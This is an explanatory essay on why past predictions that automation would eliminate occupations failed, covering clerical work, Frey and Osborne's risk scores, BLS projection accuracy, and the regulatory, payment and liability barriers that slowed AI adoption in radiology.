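# When predictions that automation would eliminate an occupation failed, and what that implies for AI

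## What a prediction of job displacement claims

In the 1960s, as American employers installed their first office computers, forecasters warned that the machines would cut clerical work, but it kept growing. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a review for the US National Commission for Employment Policy, reports that clerical workers rose from 12 percent of employed Americans in 1950 to 19.6 percent in 1980, when they numbered just over 19 million.

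People have long warned that machines would take jobs. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Matt Robinson, Chicago Booth Review, November 2026) starts its list of such warnings in 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would make her subjects beggars. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the worry "technological unemployment" in 1930. Enough of these warnings have proved wrong to support an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that can be called historical reassurance: past predictions of displacement failed, so the current ones will fail too. The strength of that argument depends on why the old predictions failed, and working that out requires being fairly exact about what a forecaster is claiming.

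### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one piece of work that an employer could hand to a machine separately, such as reading a scan or counting cash. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does, and an occupation is all the jobs of the same kind. The UN International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), a model for national statistics, similarly defines a job as the tasks and duties of one person and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar.

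A job can involve much more than the task a machine is predicted to take over. Radiologists look for abnormalities in scans, but they also check their findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, tell the other doctors and sign the report. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, he was drawing a conclusion about the whole job from a forecast about one task, reading scans.

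Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to a technology as the share of its tasks that the technology could do or speed up. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) assessed 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 scored the tasks. By this test, language models alone would speed up about 15 percent of all US worker tasks, and models with additional software built around them would speed up 47 to 56 percent. The raters had the models of 2023 in mind, and later models can do much more.

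These percentages measure exposure to the technology and don't forecast job loss. Eloundou and colleagues don't predict when employers will adopt it, and they define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". The basic score also ignores how important each task is to an occupation, which is why barbers came out with fairly high exposure. The same score can mean different things for different workers in an occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that junior workers tend to do a narrow set of tasks and experienced workers a wider one, so a machine might do nearly everything a trainee does but only a fraction of what the trainee's supervisor does.

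Automation is partial when machines take over some of a job's tasks and full when they take over all of them. Full automation is rare. James Bessen, in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job* (2016), went through the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one that automation had since eliminated, the elevator operator. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. From here on, displacement means only a fall in the number of people an occupation employs because machines do its work.

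### From a capable machine to a lost job

Anyone who predicts displacement is committed to four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. The machine can do the task.
2. Employers adopt the machine, which means that they put it to actual use at work.
3. The task leaves the job, so that workers no longer spend time on it.
4. Employers need fewer people and employ fewer.

Robinson complains in Chicago Booth Review that most public forecasters argue at length that machines can do certain tasks, then move straight to claiming that jobs will be lost. The complaint is fair, because evidence that a machine can do a task doesn't show that anyone will buy it. Adoption doesn't settle the effect on employment either. If a radiologist still has to look at every scan that the software has read, the hospital has adopted the software, but reading scans is still part of the radiologist's job.

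Even when the machine works, this chain can break in four common ways. Adoption can be slow because the equipment is expensive, the rules require a person, or the firm would have to reorganise to use it. Demand can grow because automation makes the product cheaper, and customers buy so much more of it that employers need as many workers as before. Workers can spend the freed hours on other tasks in the same job, which is called task reallocation. And the technology can create new tasks that employers hire people to do, as when the number of computer and peripheral equipment operators in the United States rose from 868 in 1950 to over 400,000 in 1980.

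### Employment, output and labour per unit

The claim that employers will need fewer people looks like the safest of the four. If a machine does half the work, surely half the workers can go? Whether they do depends on an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

**employment = output sold × labour needed per unit of output**

Automation lowers the labour needed per unit, but it does not determine how many units are made. Suppose a workshop sells 100 chairs a day and each chair takes one worker a full day, so the workshop employs 100 people. A machine then halves the labour needed per chair.

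| | Chairs sold per day | Worker-days per chair | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| After, sales up by a fifth | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| After, sales double | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| After, sales triple | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |

The machine is equally good in the last three rows. If automation removes a fraction *s* of the labour in each unit, output has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep employment constant, which is 2 when *s* is one half and 10 when *s* is nine tenths. Bessen reports that during the 19th century, machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the number of weaving jobs went up. Unless weavers' hours changed a lot, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Full automation is different in kind, because when labour per unit is zero, employment is zero however much the firm sells.

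Hunt and Hunt found the same pattern among American office workers. The finance industry was probably the heaviest user of office automation, and between 1972 and 1982 clerical workers became a smaller share of its staff. That change alone would have removed 138,000 clerical jobs, or 6.9 percent of the 1972 number. Over the same years, growth in the whole economy and faster growth in finance together added 881,000, so clerical employment in finance rose by 37 percent, to 2.75 million. Hunt and Hunt acknowledge the calculation's limits. The clerical share of staff is only a rough stand-in for labour per unit of output, and 1982 was a recession year. Dividing the total this way also does not establish what caused each part, such as whether computers helped finance to grow by making its services cheaper.

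Hunt and Hunt's criticism of other forecasters follows from the identity. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University, who expected office automation to sharply reduce the need for clerical workers, assumed a revolution in office technology but took their demand figures from a government projection that did not include it. Hunt and Hunt objected that a revolution of that size would lower costs and prices, and so raise sales. A forecaster who cuts labour per unit but leaves output on its old path will always forecast fewer jobs than there would have been without the technology.

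*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points in the runs where sales responded least to lower prices, and by 0.7 points or less in the runs where they responded most. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so the exact figures are weak evidence about any real economy, but they show that machines can do a similar share of the work while displacing very different numbers of people.

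### Why the reason for a failure matters

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. He was wrong about what machines could do by 1985, but his error is no evidence about what would have happened to employment if he had been right.

In the 1980s, J. David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology expected breakthroughs in voice input and artificial intelligence to reduce clerical employment in banking and insurance dramatically during the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt doubted that anyone should base policy on AI, a technology "which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s". They were right about the 1990s. But their objection was that the technology was not ready, so it doesn't reassure clerks in 2026, when software that takes dictation and drafts letters is common in offices.

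The other reasons for failure last longer, but none is certain to last. Slow adoption may only postpone displacement. Growing demand protects an occupation until that demand is satisfied. According to Bessen's *Automation and Jobs*, automation first raised employment in the US textile, steel and car industries, then reduced it once demand was satiated. Task reallocation works as long as the job still includes useful tasks that the machine cannot do. New tasks keep people employed as long as people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. A long list of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence about AI unless it gives the reason each one failed.

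### When a prediction has failed

To judge whether a prediction failed, we need to know what the forecaster claimed, by when, and how to measure the outcome. Simon's prediction meets this standard because it has a date and a clear claim, although the claim is about what machines can do, not about jobs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent, Chicago Booth Review reports. Those five years have not passed, so the prediction has not failed yet, whatever the current unemployment rate. Elon Musk's remark that in a benign AI future "probably none of us will have a job" has no date, and it is hard to see what could refute it.

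Employment totals for an occupational group can change for reasons unrelated to automation. The 1980 US census moved 1.65 million cashiers from the clerical group to the sales group, so the published totals understate the growth of clerical work between 1970 and 1980. Hunt and Hunt had to convert every census to the 1970 categories before comparing them. The breadth of the category also matters. Clerical employment as a whole grew through the 1970s, but the number of typists fell by 23 percent, so a prediction of decline would have been much more accurate for typists than for clerks.

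A displacement forecast can reasonably be counted as a failure if the number of people in the named occupation has not fallen roughly as predicted by the deadline, with the occupation defined as it was when the forecast was made. A forecast still counts as a failure under this rule if the fall comes 20 years late, and it should, but that failure doesn't show that the next generation of workers is safe. A forecast can also come true by luck, if the number falls on time for another reason, such as a recession or a change in taste.

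### The occupation and the people in it

The size of an occupation is also an incomplete guide to how its workers fare. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose work was well suited to automation by computers. Over roughly four decades, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent, but their wages rose by 39 percent. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent, but their wages fell by 13 percent. Judged by employment alone, a prediction that computers would hurt inventory clerks would look wrong, even though their wages fell.

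Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers automated. Accounting software removed filing and simple arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems removed the tracking and pricing calculations and left counting stock and filling shelves, which many more people could do. Across the 303 US occupations in their data from 1980 to 2018, pay tended to rise when the remaining tasks demanded more expertise and fall when they demanded less.

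A prediction of displacement may concern incumbents, the people already in an occupation when automation arrives, or later cohorts, who would have entered it afterwards. The distinction matters because an occupation can shrink while most incumbents keep their jobs, if employers stop replacing those who leave. In the least price-responsive runs of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, people lost 21.6 jobs on average, 13.0 through reduced hiring and 8.6 through layoffs. Autor and Thompson write that new work usually goes to different people from those whose skills have lost their value, and that factory workers displaced by machines rarely became computer programmers.

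## How well past displacement forecasts have done

In the 1950s and 1960s, Americans' fears about computers and industrial automation led Congress to hold hearings and a presidential commission to write a multivolume report. Handel (2022) recounts the episode in a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts and projects American jobs. The issue faded after the economy picked up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent.

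Alarms like that one, or like Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of machines that could do any human work, are hard to score because they don't specify which occupations will shrink or by how much. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that new technologies could displace between 400 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030 (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues 2025), but it is too early to score that forecast. An older American estimate is easier to test because it gives a separate number for each of 702 occupations.

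### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) thought that machine learning had made this assumption too narrow. They expected machines to soon do driving and legal writing, neither of which is routine, so they needed a new way to rank occupations by how easily machines could take them over.

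At a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, using the job descriptions and task lists in O\*NET. They gave an occupation a 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. The 37 occupations that received a 1 included accountants, loan officers, cashiers, taxi drivers and dishwashers, and the 33 that received a 0 included surgeons, judges, plumbers, waiters and hairdressers.

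Next they chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent what they thought would be hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and handling objects. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne then used a statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier to relate the nine ratings to the 70 labels. For each occupation, the program computed a score *f* from the ratings and converted that score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of zero gives one half and a large positive score gives a number close to 1. They tested the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it classify the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. It scored about 0.89 on a scale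 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But this test only measures agreement with the workshop's own labels, so if the workshop was wrong about accountants, the program could repeat that mistake and still score well.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) used a program to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations, which together had 138 million jobs, could be automated. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of US employment, those between 0.3 and 0.7 for 19 percent, and those below 0.3 for 33 percent.

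Frey and Osborne qualified this number in places. They called the jobs potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and the possibility that workers would spend freed time on other tasks. They avoided predicting how long the remaining engineering problems would take, and noted that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, had promised in 1970 a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Of the four claims behind a displacement forecast, they made only the first, that machines could do the tasks.

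Elsewhere, Frey and Osborne were less guarded, writing that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast of lost jobs. Even Handel, a careful critic, calls it a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall 47 percent over 20 years. The figure was not a forecast of total employment, so the growth of total employment since 2013 does not refute it.

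### Testing the scores

The scores can still be tested in a weaker way. If they capture how automation affects employment, occupations with high scores should have grown more slowly than the others.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) compared the automation probabilities of 701 occupations with the change in US employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the rest by 10.9 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth better. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the probabilities accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in growth, and they added nothing reliable once the analysis included whether an occupation was routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive.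 Routine office and sales occupations had grown by about 1 percent, and the other groups by 11 or 12 percent. The probabilities mostly reflected a pattern in routine clerical work that economists already knew about.

Coelli and Borland blame the hand labels. The workshop marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O\*NET tasks include interviewing workers and advising managers. It also assumed that data was available, which ignored the work of collecting it. The 47 percent also depends on the cut-off for high risk. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, 64 percent of jobs are at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31 percent with 0.9. One of their objections is weaker now, because they thought that interpreting financial information was beyond AI, and language models do a fair amount of that.

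The workshop had judged that the technology of 2013 could do all the tasks of those 37 occupations. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, pointed out that none of them had been completely automated. He reasoned that either the workshop's judgments were wrong or there were large economic or technical obstacles to automating even the occupations that machines could do.

The scores did much better in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They accounted for 18.5 percent of the variation in how occupations' shares of the workforce changed between 2010 and 2019. BLS's projections accounted for 25.6 percent, and adding the scores raised that by 8.3 percentage points. Atalay seems to use broader groups, such as "therapists, nurses, veterinarians", which would smooth out erratic changes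 in small occupations and probably explains much of the difference from Coelli and Borland's results. The scores also had a correlation of 0.79 with how routine an occupation is, which supports Coelli and Borland's view of what the scores measure.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more automation and faster productivity growth, published a more dismissive assessment nine years after the forecast. ITIF's *Oops* reports a correlation of only 0.26 between occupations' risk scores and their job losses from 2013 to the end of 2021. That correlation is weak, but it points in the same direction as the other results. ITIF also misstates the forecast, claiming that Frey and Osborne predicted technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs.

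Outside the United States, risk scores have ranked occupations reasonably well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used a different method to estimate that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk. Its *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) follows 38 occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Every group that shrank was one the OECD had rated high-risk. But food preparation assistants, the group with the highest risk, grew faster than every other group except computing professionals, and countries with more jobs at risk didn't have slower employment growth. The OECD published its risk estimates only in 2018, using a 2012 survey, so most of the growth had already happened.

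These tests suggest that forecasters have some ability to predict which occupations automation will hold back. They have been much worse at predicting how many jobs will be lost. High-risk occupations as a group didn't shrink in these years, and their slower growth may also reflect trade, offshoring and changes in what people buy.

### The occupations that writers called doomed

Handel tested a different sort of prediction, the claim that books and papers on automation often make in passing that robots or AI will soon take over a particular occupation. He collected 27 of the occupations named and looked up what had happened to them. He separated the 17 that earlier computing had probably already affected from the ten it probably had not. Then he compared BLS's projections for 2008 to 2018 with the outcome.

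| Percentage change in employment, 2008–18 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations little touched by earlier computing | +8.7 | +13.9 |
| Occupations touched by earlier computing | +7.1 | +2.7 |
| Both groups together | +7.8 | +7.5 |
| All US occupations | +10.1 | +6.6 |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 | +49.4 |
| Freight and warehouse labourers | −0.8 | +27.5 |
| Journalists | −6.3 | −28.3 |
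| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Telemarketers | −11.1 | −50.9 |

The ten occupations in the top row were forecast to be displaced, but they grew twice as fast as employment overall. Seven of them involve physical work, such as cleaning, gardening, serving fast food, driving and moving goods. In 2018 no machine could do most of that work reliably, so for these occupations the forecast seems to have been wrong about what the technology could do. The result is weak evidence of what happens to office workers when software can do much of their work.

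BLS's projection for the two groups in the table together was almost exactly right, but only because it was too low for one and too high for the other. Handel sees no reason in this record to suppose that the projections systematically underestimate job losses. That is fair for the group as a whole, and some of the shortfall in the second row is part of a shortfall in the whole economy. But it is less reassuring for someone who took up telemarketing in 2008 expecting a gradual decline. BLS's 2010 projection was even further off. Atalay notes that it had the number of telemarketers growing by 7 percent over the next decade, and the number fell by almost half.

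Employment in an occupation can also fall steeply for reasons other than automation. BLS researchers attribute the decline in telemarketers mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 percent, against a projected 3 percent, but Handel warns that offshoring makes it hard to tell how much of that decline automation caused.

### How accurate official projections are

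As Atalay describes the method, BLS starts with a projection of economic growth rather than with what machines can do. It then projects each industry's output and the labour that industry will need per unit of output. BLS uses a table of each industry's mix of occupations to turn the industry totals into numbers of cashiers or nurses. The method therefore includes the growth in output that many automation forecasts leave out. It accounts for new technology through the labour needed per unit and the mix of occupations, and BLS relies heavily on past trends to project both.

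Neal Rosenthal, who ran the projections office at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reviewed its record in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999). He concluded that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately, but that its accuracy had not increased over time.

In its latest evaluation, the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024, BLS reports that it got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups. That is only slightly better than the 82 percent a forecaster would have scored by predicting growth for every group, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS also compared its projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The BLS projections were closer for 475 detailed occupations, and the naive model was closer for 345. Total employment grew by 12.9 percent over the decade, about twice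 the 6.5 percent that BLS had projected.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often gets the direction of change right but has historically understated the overall shift in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The errors involve growth as well as decline. For example, BLS projected a 23 percent rise in the number of data scientists, and the actual rise was 553 percent.

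One reason for this is that BLS's methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change," as its staff acknowledge in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). The methods assume that technology will change at the same overall pace as in the past, and staff adjust the projections for a new technology only when they have clear evidence of its effects on employment. This caution worked well for truck drivers, whose numbers rose while self-driving trucks remained in development. It worked less well for photographic process workers, whose employment fell almost three times as much as BLS projected.

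The years in which researchers have tested these forecasts were also unusually calm. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured changes in the structure of American employment back to 1880 and found less disruption between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period. A method that assumes a steady pace will look accurate in such a period, but that doesn't show how well it would do when change is faster.

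### One occupation in 271

People who want to reassure workers often quote Bessen's finding that automation has eliminated only one of the occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator. The magazine Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* presents the finding as grounds for optimism about AI, and Fox News ran the headline *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

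Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations of 1950 to 2010. Census researchers merge an occupation into a larger category when it becomes too small, so he checked why each renamed or merged occupation had changed. According to Fox News, 32 had disappeared because demand for the service fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

Bessen's count includes only occupations that vanished, and most displacement doesn't go that far. In Handel's data, the number of word processors and typists fell by 80 percent between 1999 and 2018, and the number of telephone operators fell by 90 percent, to about 5,000. Both would still count as surviving occupations. The count also excludes jobs, such as telegraph operator, that technology ended by making a product obsolete. That distinction is reasonable for studying automation, but it leaves out workers who also lost their jobs to technology.

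Many people who quote Bessen make a broader claim than he did. He argued that automation is almost always partial, and that partial automation can raise or lower employment. He accepted that new AI might fully automate jobs in future, but thought this unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near term. His census comparison ends in 2010, which is too early to test that prediction.

### Picking the cases

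Critics and defenders of the forecasts can both easily find occupations that support their case. ITIF contrasts insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores and grew by 16.4 percent, with recreational therapists, who had the lowest and shrank by 8.9 percent. Coelli and Borland mention personal care aides, whose numbers nearly doubled to over 2 million despite a high risk score. Someone defending the forecasts could just as accurately cite telemarketers, typists or ticket agents.

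Handel's 27 occupations have a similar problem, because they are the examples that automation writers favored. To address this, he also examines the occupations that lost the most jobs. Between 1999 and 2018, 81 occupations shrank by more than 45 percent. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, only 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999. The largest losers included data entry keyers, sewing machine operators and file clerks. Handel attributes most of the big falls to technologies that were already decades old, such as personal computers, which were still eliminating clerical jobs while automation writers focused on the newest robots.

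Complete lists of forecasts are better evidence than examples because critics can check the misses as well as the hits. BLS and Frey and Osborne both gave numbers for whole sets of occupations before the outcomes were known.

### The BLS categories and projections of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 BLS published its projections for 2025 to 2035 and, for the first time, a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five outside measures. Three, including Eloundou and colleagues', are theoretical estimates of which work AI could help with. The other two use records of what people ask AI systems to do, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot.

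The five measures have different scales, so BLS converts each one to a rank between 0 and 1. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and usage ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would get 0.8 and 0.6. A clustering program uses these two numbers to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. For 75 occupations, at least one source had no score, so BLS estimated the missing ranks.

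BLS is much more explicit than Frey and Osborne were about what its ratings leave out. It warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages, adoption, productivity or the replacement of workers, and that low exposure doesn't make an occupation safe. Adding up the jobs in the "very high" category would not give the number of jobs at risk. The theoretical measures assume AI no more recent than mid-2023. All five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent parts, so they ignore cases where one task that AI can't do holds up all the rest. Because the categories are based on ranks, they would barely change if AI became much better at everything.

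BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will rise from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, or 3.5 percent, after growth of 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Employment is projected to fall by 4.0 percent in office and administrative support occupations and 1.4 percent in sales occupations, and to grow by 7.3 percent in computer and mathematical occupations and 2.9 percent in legal ones. These changes are gradual, as expected from a method that assumes a steady pace. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years covers a somewhat different set of workers, but it is hard to see how both could be right.

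## Slow adoption: radiologists and truck drivers

A machine can pass a test on a task years before any employer uses it for that task. The test measures how often the machine is right on a fixed set of cases. An employer also needs to know how it handles other cases, who is liable for its mistakes, and whether the law lets it work without a person. In the mid-2010s, forecasters writing about radiologists and truck drivers often skipped these questions, and both occupations have grown since.

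Automation was further along in radiology than in trucking. By 2017 software could beat radiologists on some narrow tests, yet hospitals still paid radiologists to read the scans. Self-driving trucks didn't begin regular driverless freight runs on American highways until 2025.

### What Hinton predicted

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists. He added that it might take ten years, or until 2026, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff and hasn't looked down.

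Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task without human help from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was well placed to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators would react, which is outside a computer scientist's expertise. Gans and his co-authors later studied what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep for at least a while, such as choosing the image and overruling the software. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

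A radiology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, often takes five or six years. If hospitals had followed the advice and stopped taking residents in 2017, few new radiologists would have qualified after about 2022, and the country would be short of several years of recruits.

### What imaging software can do

In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists and took less than a second per scan. On this one narrow test, Hinton's prediction came true almost at once. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains why such models haven't taken over reading scans in general.

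Most radiology AI models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT scan shows lung nodules. A radiologist who wanted help with even a modest part of a day's work would have to run dozens of models, and would get a list of separate answers instead of a description of the image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of American imaging. One reason for this concentration is that developers need many examples labelled by experts, and there aren't enough for less common scans.

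Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model gets scans from a new hospital, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Among models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. Developers also often leave out blurred, badly angled or ambiguous images, so their tests contain too many scans that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

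Newer generative models can write a whole report on an image, so in principle they aren't limited to answering one question. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, compared four of them. Depending on the model, 28 to 67 percent of the output was acceptable and 5 to 55 percent contained hallucinations, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Results like these go out of date quickly, but the models differed so much that a hospital would have had to choose carefully among them.

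Counts of the software on the market vary. Mousa reports over 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), roughly three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Knowable Magazine reports 1,400 medical AI devices as of early 2026, also with three-quarters in radiology, or about 1,050. The FDA keeps adding to its list, and Mousa probably used an older version. Neither count measures how much of a radiologist's work the software covers, since a thousand programs that each answer one question can still leave most of the work to a radiologist.

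### Software as an assistant

Hospitals adopted an earlier generation of imaging software quickly, but it saved radiologists no time. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist still reads the image. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 percent of US mammograms.

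The software did little for patients. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which the seven clinics that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many doctors apparently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean. In 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for mammograms read with the software.

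The case for keeping a person in the process is that people and software make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. He argues against replacing the radiologists because they would catch some of the 5 percent that the tool misses. But this works only if radiologists can tell when to overrule the tool, which the mammography trials suggest is hard. His argument also leaves out cost. If software became much better than people, a hospital might decide that the few extra nodules weren't worth a radiologist's salary.

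Modern tools still save little time when a radiologist has to check them. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study of four commercial products in which some radiologists read each case 6 to 17 seconds faster, with no gain in accuracy and more false positives. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his company's software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves close to an hour per shift. That would be a more meaningful saving, but Chang sells the product.

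### Why a radiologist still has to sign

If imaging software only assists, or sorts scans by urgency, the FDA requires its maker to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. A licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report. If the software is to work alone, the maker must also prove that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it can't read reliably. Mousa explains that the FDA asks for more because a fault in unsupervised software could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

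IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, is one of the few products on the second route. It can examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the eye disease, needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Makers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so the products hospitals can buy tend to lag behind the best research.

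Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let cleared software sign the report would save the cost of the radiologist but lose that payment.

Insurers are also wary of AI, because diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts in the United States and one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Malpractice contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". To get around this, the maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for damages from the software's errors, provided they use the device exactly as the FDA label prescribes.

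Each of these barriers requires a physician to read the scan, so removing one would change little. The FDA's standard and the insurers' exclusions respond to real weaknesses in the software, so both should become smaller barriers as the software improves. Medicare's payment rule, however, would apply even to a program that never made a mistake, unless Congress or the agency that runs Medicare changed it.

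### Reading without a radiologist

Software will most likely start working alone on normal chest X-rays, because hospitals take so many and most of the reports are short. In a study of 1,529 patients, an autonomous product called ChestLink had nearly 27 percent higher sensitivity for abnormal images than radiologists' reports, meaning it caught more of them, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. But a program can miss very little by treating every doubtful image as abnormal and sending it to a person. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*, which apparently covers the same study, puts the share of X-rays that software could safely have reported alone at 7.8 percent, or about 120 images, and most of those would have been quick for a radiologist to report.

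At RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, radiologists debated whether AI could read chest X-rays autonomously. Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine called totally autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", Klenske reports. Hong thought it could become possible once the software had no hallucinations, was consistent across all findings and had a clear legal framework. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey reports another chest radiologist's point that no pathologist re-checks an automated white blood cell count. Medicine can therefore stop checking a machine once it is reliable enough, although a blood count is one number and an X-ray can show hundreds of conditions.

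Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, made the narrower claim that AI is right 99.97 percent of the time when it reads essentially negative scans of low-risk patients (quoted in Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*). This is weak evidence for unsupervised reading, because a program that called every scan negative would score 100 percent on the same patients. The more important measure is how often the software calls a scan negative when it isn't.

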